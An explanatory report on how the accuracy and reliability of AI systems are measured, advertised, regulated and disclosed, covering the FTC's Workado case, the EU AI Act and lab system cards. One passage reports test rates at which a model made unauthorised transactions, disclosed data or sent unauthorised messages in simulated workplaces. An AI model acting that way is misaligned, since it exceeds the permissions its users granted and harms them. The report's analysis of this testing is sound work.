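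Natural frequencies apply best to AI tools that give yes/no outputs, such as text detectors and facial recognition. These tools pose the same base-rate problem as a mammogram, and the results for managers suggest that the benefit isn't limited to medicine. The main difficulty is that no single base rate suits every buyer, but a detector's maker could print separate counts for schools and magazines.

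Frequencies lose most of their benefit when they describe a chatbot's accuracy. "Of 1,000 tax questions, 900 right, 60 wrong and 40 declined" is clear, but it saves the reader no multiplication, so there is no reason to expect an improvement like the one from 4% to 24%. Frequencies have also had mixed results with AI advice. Counts are still useful because the writer has to say what was counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it does not say which people the figure describes, and "90% accurate" similarly does not say which questions the figure describes.

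The test consequence graphic works when each result leads to a predictable action, such as a disciplinary hearing after an essay is flagged. It would suit a billing chatbot better than a general one, because people might act on a general chatbot's answers in many different ways.

Likelihood ratios are riskier with AI than with medical tests. Multiplying them assumes that the tests make independent errors, but two text detectors built on similar data may wrongly flag the same writers. In the worst case, a second detector flags the same texts as the first, and the chance that a flagged submission to the magazine is AI-written stays at 31%, while multiplying the odds by 45 a second time would give 95%.

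Absolute rates before and after a change suit almost any system, as long as both versions were measured on the same test. Giving the numbers of right and wrong answers together, as in "98 right and 2 wrong in 100", also works for any system and avoids framing the result as only a gain or only a loss. Fact boxes need a comparison group of people doing the same task without the system, which AI tests often lack. The experiment on chatbots and medical advice by Bean and colleagues had such a group, so its results could be presented in a fact box.

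A numerical range is a suitable way to show the sampling error of any AI score. But it could make a chatbot's score look more certain than it is, because it leaves out the larger doubt about whether the test resembled the reader's questions. The trust results also may not fully apply to AI developers, because the sources in those experiments were mostly official, while a developer is selling the product it measures.

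When nobody can express a doubt as a range, a specific caveat seems better than "some uncertainty". The energy company could write "we tested this only on customers who pay by direct debit". Van der Bles and colleagues did not test statements like this about the quality of the evidence, leaving them to future research. In *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues reviewed 413 experiments and found that few dealt with deep uncertainty, which probabilities do not capture well and which is often the most important kind for a general chatbot.

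## Legal limits on accuracy claims

Regulators act when a company advertises an AI system with an accuracy figure that is false or that the company can't support. For a few kinds of system, lawmakers also require the seller to declare how accurate the product is. No general law sets the format for advertising an AI system's accuracy.

### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a text detector like the hypothetical one. In October 2023 the company claimed on its website that its AI Content Detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text came from a person or from a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. Limited use was free, and for about a year customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited checks.

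The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated where the number came from. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's product used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado did not train it further. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it contained neither.

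The students tested the model on academic and non-academic text and published the results. Workado took its headline accuracy figure from the academic tests, although it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It ran no tests of its own on that kind of writing.

| What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy claimed by Workado, based on academic text | 98.3% |
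| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-generated non-academic text correctly detected | 53.2% |

### What the 53% leaves out

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the detector's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and one of its directors said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But that figure, 53.2% before rounding, is the detector's sensitivity, which measures how often it correctly flagged AI-generated texts and not how often it correctly passed human writing.

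The detector probably flagged far fewer human-written texts than a coin toss, which would wrongly flag half of them. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-generated, the overall accuracy would be the average of the detector's accuracy on AI-generated and human-written texts. The detector would then have passed 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human-written texts and wrongly flagged about 4%. This is only a rough estimate, because the complaint doesn't give the proportions.

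The complaint makes the coin-toss comparison more carefully, applying it to marketers who know their copy is AI-generated and want to find out whether a detector would flag it. Sensitivity is the right figure for them, but someone accused of using AI needs the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate. With the estimates above, about 93% of flags would be correct at a school where half the essays are AI-written, but only about 11% at a magazine where one submission in a hundred is. An honest claim of "74.5% accurate" would have corrected Workado's choice of test, but the magazine still could not have learned from it that most of its flags would be wrong.

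### The evidence Workado must hold

The FTC charged Workado under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, alleging that its 98% claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate support when it made the claim. Any advertiser that publishes a figure without evidence can break the law, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC voted 3–0 to finalize the settlement. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, bars the company from making misleading claims about how well any of its AI-detection products work. Whenever Workado makes a claim about their performance, it must have "competent and reliable evidence", meaning objective tests by qualified people using methods that their profession generally accepts as reliable. The evidence must be recent and extensive enough,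 and must support the claim when considered with all other relevant evidence, which makes it hard to advertise only the best of several results.

Workado also has to keep detailed records of its tests, including:

- the proportions of human and AI-generated text in the test data,
- the reasons why those data suit the product's expected uses,
- its statistical analyses, including tables of correct and wrong flags, and
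- any studies or customer complaints that cast doubt on a claim.

An FTC official could use these records to detect a misleading base rate. On the estimates above, a seller could raise the same detector's measured accuracy from 74.5% to about 95% by testing it on texts of which only 1% were AI-generated. A customer reading the advertisement could not see how the seller had raised the figure.

The FTC apparently considered giving customers some of this information. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. But this duty appears in neither the proposed version of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final one. Both still refer to a missing provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which suggests that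 someone removed it from an earlier draft.

During the public consultation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its detectors' efficacy on its website and submit them to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection. The order therefore requires Workado to hold the evidence but not to publish it.

Workado must email subscribers about the settlement and tell them that it claimed 98% accuracy and, according to the FTC, had no proof. The required wording includes neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2% figure, so subscribers learn that the old figure was unsupported but not how much to trust the tool. The order includes no fine or refunds, but a future violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

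### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

In the Workado case, anyone could compare the advertisement with published test results, but outsiders couldn't check the figure at issue in the dispute between Texas and Pieces Technologies a year earlier. Pieces sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same limit.

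In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies under the state's consumer protection law. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that his office found the company's advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and accused the office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. Paxton's office gave no rate of its own and did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. The settlement therefore doesn't establish whether the advertised rate was accurate.

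Pieces paid no penalty in its settlement with the Texas attorney general. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), if the company advertises its products with an accuracy metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. It must also tell customers about harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products.

The definition matters because "1 per 100,000" is incomplete without a unit. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then. One severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 in total, while one per 100,000 sentences would mean about 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences.

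How Pieces measures the rate matters just as much. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces selects summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews those. If the second AI misses an error, no physician sees it and the measured error rate is too low. A hospital would also need to know how many summaries Pieces checked, because by the rule of three it takes about 300,000 checks without an error to support the claim. The duty to disclose the method should make Pieces reveal the second AI's role, but it doesn't expressly require the company to publish how many summaries it checked or how many errors that AI misses.

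Each settlement binds only the company that signed it, but both show other sellers how regulators interpret existing law. Law360 also cites 2023 FTC guidance, under which a performance claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or under certain conditions.

### Accuracy declarations under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are, whether or not they advertise it. A provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules cover providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in some regulated products.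 A general chatbot that answers household questions is not normally considered high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. It sets no minimum percentage. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. If a recruitment tool was tested only on applications for office jobs and was likely to do worse on applications from nurses, the provider would therefore have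 to disclose the likely drop in performance.

The Act leaves the choice of metric open. The maker of the hypothetical text detector could declare the detector's accuracy, sensitivity or specificity and argue that the chosen metric was relevant. Neither article expressly requires the maker to declare the positive predictive value at the buyer's base rate.

The duties in Articles 13 and 15 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026 but did not change the articles' wording.

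| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before their compliance date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, not just the copies already sold, so a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without declaring its accuracy. Developers often replace the models inside their products, so many products may lose the exemption quickly, but that depends on which changes regulators treat as significant.

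The duties for regulated products may also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 15, because another product law already gives equivalent protection.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, so a standard on accuracy could settle which metrics to report. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 the European committee had published a standard on quality management but was still working on those for transparency, risk management and datasets.

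The accuracy standard is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on accuracy. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned content as terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to speed up development, the European standards bodies may skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well and leave any comments for the next version. The first providers may still have to choose their metrics without a finished standard.

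### Labels for medical AI

US regulations already require some medical device makers to break down their test results. Medical image analysers, for example, mark possible abnormalities on scans for a doctor to check. Their labels must describe the intended patients and summarise the performance tests, including results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment.

Suppose an analyser finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. If three-quarters of the tumours in the test are large, its overall sensitivity is 86%. Given only this average, a clinic that mostly sees early disease would greatly overestimate how many tumours the analyser would find, and the missed tumours might be the ones for which early treatment could help most.

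In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance recommending a similar approach for AI-enabled devices in general. The agency asked makers to examine performance across groups of patients and clinical sites, and to explain performance and known limitations in the label. Unlike the regulation on image analysers, guidance is not binding.

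These labels mainly reach hospitals and doctors. Patients can look up the summaries that the FDA publishes for many of the devices it clears, but they would first have to know which software analyzed their scan.

### Punishing claims or prescribing disclosure

The four sets of rules would catch different failures.

| | Task mix | Base rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado order | Yes, since the evidence must suit the expected uses | If the FTC inspects the records | Only if the claim would otherwise mislead |
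| Pieces settlement | If the disclosed method describes the cases tested | Unlikely | Partly, since the company must define "severe" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Mostly, through conditions and groups | Only if the provider picks a suitable metric | Partly, through the description of risks |
| US rule on image analysers | Yes, through the breakdown of results | Partly, through the make-up of the test data | Partly, through stages of disease |

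These rules are weakest on base rates. A seller can satisfy most of them by disclosing the correct sensitivity and false positive rate, and leave the buyer to work out how many flags will be wrong. Health professionals often get that calculation wrong, so disclosing these figures would probably not protect a school or a magazine.

Agencies can punish unsupported claims about many kinds of product under the same law. The FTC didn't need a special rule for text detectors, or an agreed metric, to act against Workado, and it could use the same law against a chatbot developer. But the process is slow, and it starts only after the claims are made. Workado had stopped running the advertisements about ten months before the FTC announced its case, and by then customers had already relied on them. An agency also has to find the evidence, which was easy in this case because the model's makers had published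 their tests, but would be much harder if a developer kept its data private.

Requiring disclosure beforehand gives buyers information even when nobody has complained. However, it imposes costs on every provider, including honest ones, and a declaration can meet the legal wording without being very useful. The instructions the EU requires are also written for the deployer, the employer or bank that uses the system, and the job applicant or borrower may never see them. Employers must tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used, but not how accurate it is.

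The AI Act will require providers of most systems for the listed uses to put their instructions in a public EU database, where a rejected applicant could find the declared accuracy. Systems for policing, migration and border control are exempt, so someone stopped after a facial recognition alert could not look up the system's instructions there.

Many misleading figures also come from people and organizations that aren't advertising a product, so these rules don't cover them. Examples include a newspaper that turns "86% of questions produced a conflict" into "wrong 86% of the time" and a police force that divides its false alerts by the number of faces it scanned. The developer of a general chatbot can avoid most of the duties by publishing no accuracy figure. Its users must then rely on outside testers and on whatever the developer chooses to report.

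## Ways for labs and evaluators to report reliability

The law rarely requires a particular format, so developers and outside testers can report reliability in almost any way, from a one-line warning to a document of several hundred pages. Most options fall into six formats.

| Format | What a reader learns | Cost to produce | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Errors happen | Almost nothing | Looks the same whether 1% or 30% of answers are wrong |
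| Single score or composite index | Which system did better on the chosen tests | One test, or one set of tests | Hides the task mix and the severity of errors |
| Table by task type | Where the system is weak | Enough test cases for every row | The publisher picks the rows |
| Fact box in natural frequencies | How many answers are right, wrong and seriously wrong | Graders who can judge severity | Has room for only one task mix |
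| Reliability profile | Whether results repeat and hold up when conditions change | Many runs of every task | Readers average the parts or pick one |
| Confidence mark on each answer | Which answers to check first | Calibration for every kind of question | Readers disagree about what it means |

### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the practice of publishing a model with a standard description of its limits. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, what it shouldn't be used for and how it did in tests. The paper recommends breaking the results down by groups of people and by conditions, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. One example card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender.

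A year later, Sendak, Gao and colleagues at Duke University adapted the idea for hospitals in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page label gives clinicians directions for use and warnings, like those on a medicine. The example label describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its results table gives the base rate in each group of patients next to the positive predictive value, so doctors can find a group where sepsis is about as common as on their own ward and see how often an alert is right. Neither the Workado order nor the EU AI Act expressly requires a seller to publish these figures.

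AI labs now publish system cards with their major models. These have the same origin but different readers, mainly safety researchers, governments and large customers. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is over 200 pages long. Most of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about misuse, cyberattacks and whether the model respects restrictions. Its section on hallucinations is two short paragraphs and a chart.

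### What labs disclose about factual errors

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post doesn't define the benchmark, but it probably measures how often the model makes misleading claims about what it can do. OpenAI lists the score under "Alignment", and elsewhere in the post describes a "capability-hallucination" test that counts such claims. The post also states that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two scores (about 2.9). If this reading is right, the benchmark would count a chatbot's false claim that it can send an email, but not a wrong date for an election. Most readers will assume that 4.2% of Astra's answers contain a false fact.

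In the system card, OpenAI tests for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that both rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The test can therefore help compare models, but the public can't use it to learn how often ChatGPT is wrong. It may also favour the new model, because the questions are ones that earlier models got wrong. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but made its mistakes on different questions, would still do better. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Older models did worse on these tests partly because the jailbreaks were designed to defeat them.

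The card for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, had figures closer to what the public needs. According to the trade site AIGazine, OpenAI tested that model on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be true because each response can contain several claims. At those rates, 1,000 responses would include at least 58 wrong claims out of at least 7,250, an average of at least seven claims per response. A journalist could write "wrong once in 125 claims" or "a major error in one answer in 17", and the second is more useful to someone about to act on an answer.

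| | GPT-5.2 system card | GPT-6 Astra launch post | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use | Not defined | Conversations in which users flagged an error |
| Denominator | All claims, and all responses | Not defined | All responses |
| Severity | Separate rate for major errors | Not given | Any error counts |
| Setting | AI grader with web access | Best score at any level of effort | More than one level of effort |

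Sample sizes are another gap. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a margin of error. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does report 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and, for another test, a total of 1,810 attacks with up to 15 attempts per scenario.

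Forlini also compared archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, the surrounding program and the run. A difference of two points hardly matters for a model with 90% accuracy, but when the error rate is about 4%, it can mean twice as many errors or half as many.

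OpenAI reports the highest score achieved at any effort level. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, so production ChatGPT may give slightly different answers. The settings make a bigger difference on some tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar environments, Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set.

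Sometimes it isn't clear which model a score describes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed some prompts from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers had to search the logs to tell which model had answered. Through the API, the same prompts produced a refusal, and testers had to decide whether to count it as a failure or let the older model try. A score for "Claude Fable 5" could include another model's answers, or count as failures questions that most people using the app would have seen answered.

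Anthropic separates errors in a way that would have made OpenAI's 4.2% easier to interpret. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, which concern the material a model is given. It also tests whether the model goes along with a false premise or gives in to pressure from the user. Someone who asks general questions needs the factual results, while an office worker who uploads contracts needs the input results.

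### General warnings and confidence marks

OpenAI has long displayed a warning near ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning is easy to add and always true, but it is the same whether the answer is about the capital of Norway or a drug dose, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Someone who took it literally would check every answer, and would often have been quicker to go straight to the source.

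A company could make the warning more specific, for example by telling voters that the chatbot sometimes gives last year's deadlines, but the skin lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues suggests that this would have only a small effect. Making answers easier to check may matter more than the wording of the warning. In a study reported by CyberScoop, the most important measure of an answer's usefulness to a voter was whether it linked to the state election website. The chatbots included that link less than 40% of the time.

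Confidence marks are meant to help users decide what to check. In 2023, Google added a related feature to its chatbot Bard (now Gemini), a button that compares the answer with search results and highlights statements that the results seem to support or contradict. Putting a confidence percentage on every answer would be harder, because the developer would have to test the percentages on every kind of question and readjust them for each new model.

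Testing a chatbot's stated confidence only on average could be dangerous. Suppose a chatbot marks all of its answers "90% confident". It gets 94% of 900 everyday questions right and 54% of 100 questions about drug doses. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54 = 90%, so the mark looks perfectly calibrated, but nearly half of the drug answers are wrong. The AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what such a percentage meant.

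### The case for a single number

A single number is useful because people read it. "Wrong one time in ten" fits in a headline, unlike a five-part profile. A number also lets buyers compare dozens of models quickly and shows whether a new version has improved. If a publisher refuses to provide one, journalists may pick their own from the longer document and may choose a poor one.

A composite index averages several tests into one score. OpenAI's launch post includes one, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The post also gives 16 individual test results for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra does better on 15 of them but trails on the index, 61.2 to 65.7. OpenAI may have chosen tests that suit its model, or the index may cover different skills or use different settings. Whatever the reason, someone who saw only the 16 results would have thought Astra was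 ahead, which is a good argument for having an outsider put together the composite.

The choice of weights can still decide the order. Take two of those 16 results:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Average with equal weights | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Average with 70% of the weight on Humanity's Last Exam | 59.4% | 61.3% |

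Astra ranks first as long as Humanity's Last Exam counts for less than about 61% of the total score. Neither test has much to do with tax returns, so no calculation can determine the right weight for someone who wants help with one.

An average can also hide a large change in something the public cares about. Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than Sol on the Intelligence Index, although its hallucination rate on the internal benchmark was about a third of Sol's. A rule that fails an answer for falling short on any one of several criteria can instead exaggerate unreliability, as with the 90% failure rate that Bloomberg Government reported for election answers.

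A single score can also be a poor measure of progress, because benchmarks run out of room for improvement. OpenAI tests its models on four versions of HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with rubrics. Astra's scores range from 36.6 on the hard version to 95.5 on the Consensus version. It matched Sol on Consensus but scored 4.2 points higher on the version for clinicians, so publishing only the Consensus score would have shown no progress.

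Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On the standard version, this reverses the order of two older models. GPT-5.5 leads Sol 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment and trails 56.5 to 57.0 after it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both scores and the average answer length. It also warns that its safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards, because the graders and test sets change. An apparent trend across three years of cards may therefore partly reflect those changes.

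A single number is therefore most useful for comparing systems that the same tester ran on the same test at about the same time. It is much less useful as advice to the public, and participants in the loan experiment did not make better decisions when they saw "75%". A publisher that wants one number for the public could choose the share of answers that could cause serious harm in a particular use, because that is the error rate people most need to act on. The drawback is that somebody must judge which errors are serious.

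### Tables by type and reliability profiles

OpenAI's card has a good example of a table that reports results by type, though it covers harmful actions rather than factual errors. The company gave Astra tasks designed to provoke mistakes in simulated workplaces and counted what went wrong. The last column shows the results when the model must follow a policy on when to ask the user for approval, which is the default.

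| Unintended outcome | Without the approval policy | With the approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to someone outside | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall rate barely changes, but the rows show that the policy mainly prevents unwanted purchases and has no measurable effect on data protection. This can help someone decide whether to give the model access to their bank account or email. However, OpenAI does not state the number of tasks beside the table. By the rule of three, a reported rate of 0.0% could mean a true rate as high as 6% if there were 50 tasks, or 0.06% if there were 5,000.

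Tables require more test cases than single scores because each row needs its own sample. To estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 2 points either way, a tester needs some 860 cases. A table covering ten types of task would need 8,600 for the same precision in each row. With only 860 cases in total, each row would have 86 and a margin of more than 6 points either way, which is too wide to tell most rows apart.

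A reliability profile measures qualities besides accuracy, and the twelve metrics from Rabanser and colleagues are the most detailed current example. Their tests are demanding because every task must be run at least twelve times. The results are useful to a company that wants an agent to handle refunds, but most customers couldn't interpret a score for "trajectory consistency", which measures whether the agent takes the same steps each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving that metric out for creative work, where variety may be welcome, and advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them instead of the overall score.

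Full Fact wrote its five-part profile for a wider audience, with criteria such as timeliness that need little explanation. Grading by hand was the main drawback, and is one reason the first report covers only 22 questions. The charity printed the questions, its own model answers and the full analysis in an appendix, so readers can dispute individual marks. Developers can also read the appendix, and could improve their chatbots on those 22 questions without improving them on anything else.

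### Rewriting "86% accurate on voting questions"

The voting study by Gardner's nonprofit found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. A chatbot company could report this as "86% accurate on voting questions". The illustrative fact box below uses the same results.

| Seven AI services on how to vote: of 1,000 answers | |
|---|---|
| Acceptable (no wrong or outdated fact found) | 861 |
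| Wrong or outdated | 139 |
| Of those 139, able to mislead a voter about a deadline, the voting day or a necessary step | 59 |
| **About the test** | |
| Date | October 2026 |
| Source of questions | Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word |
| Products | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode; versions not given |
| Graders | Not given |
| Answers graded | Not given |
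| Not tested | Places without one of the 63 close races; questions in voters' own words; whether voters acted on the answers |

The box still hides a good deal, but it improves on "86% accurate" in two ways. It separates the errors that could lead someone to lose their vote from the rest, and readers can tell from its blank entries what to ask the nonprofit.

The largest omission is the difference between services. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear factual errors across all the study's questions. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated more than three times as often as ChatGPT, so the combined figure of 139 is accurate for neither. Since most people use one chatbot at a time, a separate box for each of the seven chatbots would be better than a single combined box.

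The 861 "acceptable" answers may include attempts that produced no usable answer. In the comparison with Spanish, 14% of English attempts produced none. If that rate is typical of the whole sample, and if the graders counted such attempts as acceptable, only about 721 of the 1,000 would be usable answers without a wrong fact. The box should have a separate row for declined answers, but Gardner's announcement doesn't give that number.

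The announcement gives the two percentages separately, so the row of 59 also depends on the assumption that every misleading answer is among the wrong or outdated ones. An answer could mislead by leaving out a required step even if every fact it states is right, so some of the 59 might belong among the 861.

Omissions are common in this field. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 29% of answers to general English questions were flawed. Of all answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate (the sum differs because of rounding). In 2026 follow-up tests for the study CyberScoop reported on, the error rates of two chatbots fell to zero in three states, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A fact box that showed only the zero error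 rate would have hidden these omissions.

The comparison with ISD also shows how much the severity row depends on the definition of "misleading". The two studies found similar shares of wrong or outdated answers, about 12% for ISD and 13.9% for Gardner's team. But ISD treated its whole 12% as potentially misleading, while Gardner's team classed only 5.9% of all answers that way. Two fact boxes with "120 able to mislead" and "59 able to mislead" would suggest that one set of chatbots was twice as dangerous, when the main difference may be how strictly the researchers used the word.

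Finally, giving counts out of 1,000 makes it look as if someone graded exactly 1,000 answers, so the box should also include the number actually graded. The margin of error on the 139 is about 21 either way if that number was 1,000, but about 48 if it was 200.

### Practical objections to fuller reporting

Labs hold the usage data that show what people use their models for. Developers can reasonably object that outsiders lack this data, so any table or fact box they make will rest on a guess about the mix of tasks. OpenAI built many of Astra's safety tests from production conversations, and it simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. It could also grade a random sample of ordinary conversations and publish error rates by topic without releasing the conversations. It couldn't grade some answers, such as advice about a dispute with a landlord when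 only the user knows the facts. The lab's average mix of tasks would also differ from any one person's, which is a reason to publish separate rates and let readers weight them.

Reliability is harder to report for products that change quickly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT. This was partway through the month in which Gardner's team took its sample, so the team's ChatGPT figure may describe neither the product before the change nor the one voters used in the last days before the election. An old figure can be unfair to developers as well as users, which gives developers a reason to pay for new tests. At a minimum, a fact box should include a date and a version, and the publisher should withdraw it or mark it as out of date when the version changes.

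Labs already keep records of corrections. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated two days after release, lists figures labelled with the wrong model's name and a wrong setting for one test. OpenAI's log for Astra records that a misconfigured test had produced wrong HealthBench scores. The launch post still lists 63.4% for the version for clinicians, while the corrected card has 64.7. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI whom Forlini interviewed, wants companies to explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a result. When the 4.2% figure briefly became 2%, such an explanation would have told readers whether OpenAI had changed the model, the questions or the grading.

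A publisher can also make a detailed table as flattering as a single score by choosing which rows to include, as with the 15 wins out of 16. Announcing the rows before testing and keeping them from one release to the next prevents the publisher from quietly dropping a category after a bad result. Having an outside body choose the rows further reduces the developer's influence. Developers can still tune their models to do well on the listed categories, but some of that tuning will benefit the public if the categories are things people need.

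Then there is the problem that hardly anyone reads long disclosures. People do care about the subject. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But few of those people would open a 200-page card. The usual answer is layered disclosure, in which each layer is short and leads to a fuller one:

1. One line beside the answer, such as "About 6 in 100 answers on how to vote could make you miss a step or a deadline. Check with your election office."
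2. A fact box, one click away.
3. A table by task type and a reliability profile.
4. The questions, answers, grading rules and change log.

Most people will stop at the first layer, so the serious errors have to appear there. A company could easily put "86% accurate" beside the answer and the 59 misleading answers in an appendix, and still claim to have disclosed everything. A simple check is to compare what people believe after reading only the first line with what they believe after reading the box. If the box makes them much more worried, the first line is misleading.

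### Outside audits

Much of this reporting depends on trusting the publisher. According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that a consensus had formed in favour of letting independent auditors inspect AI companies' systems. The auditors would have to work outside the companies, and they would check that the systems are safe and report to outsiders such as regulators and academics. Full Fact supports the idea and presents its own benchmark as a contribution to it.

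An audit differs from an ordinary outside test in how much access the tester has. Full Fact can put questions to chatbots, but it can't see what other people ask them. An auditor with inside access could draw a random sample of real conversations, confirm which model answered each one and count the refusals. That would fill most of the blank entries in the voting box and avoid disputes like the one over whether the researchers' API tests matched what voters saw on Claude's website.

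Independence is hard to guarantee, however. An auditor paid by the lab may hesitate to publish a bad result, and other testers have their own interests. Saturn and Oumi, for example, sell products that benefit from chatbots' errors. An auditor also has to choose between publishing its questions, so that others can check the grading, and keeping them secret, so that developers can't train on them. Full Fact publishes its questions, while NIST's programme uses data that developers can't see. A tester could get some of both benefits by releasing its old questions whenever it writes new ones.

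### Testing a format on readers

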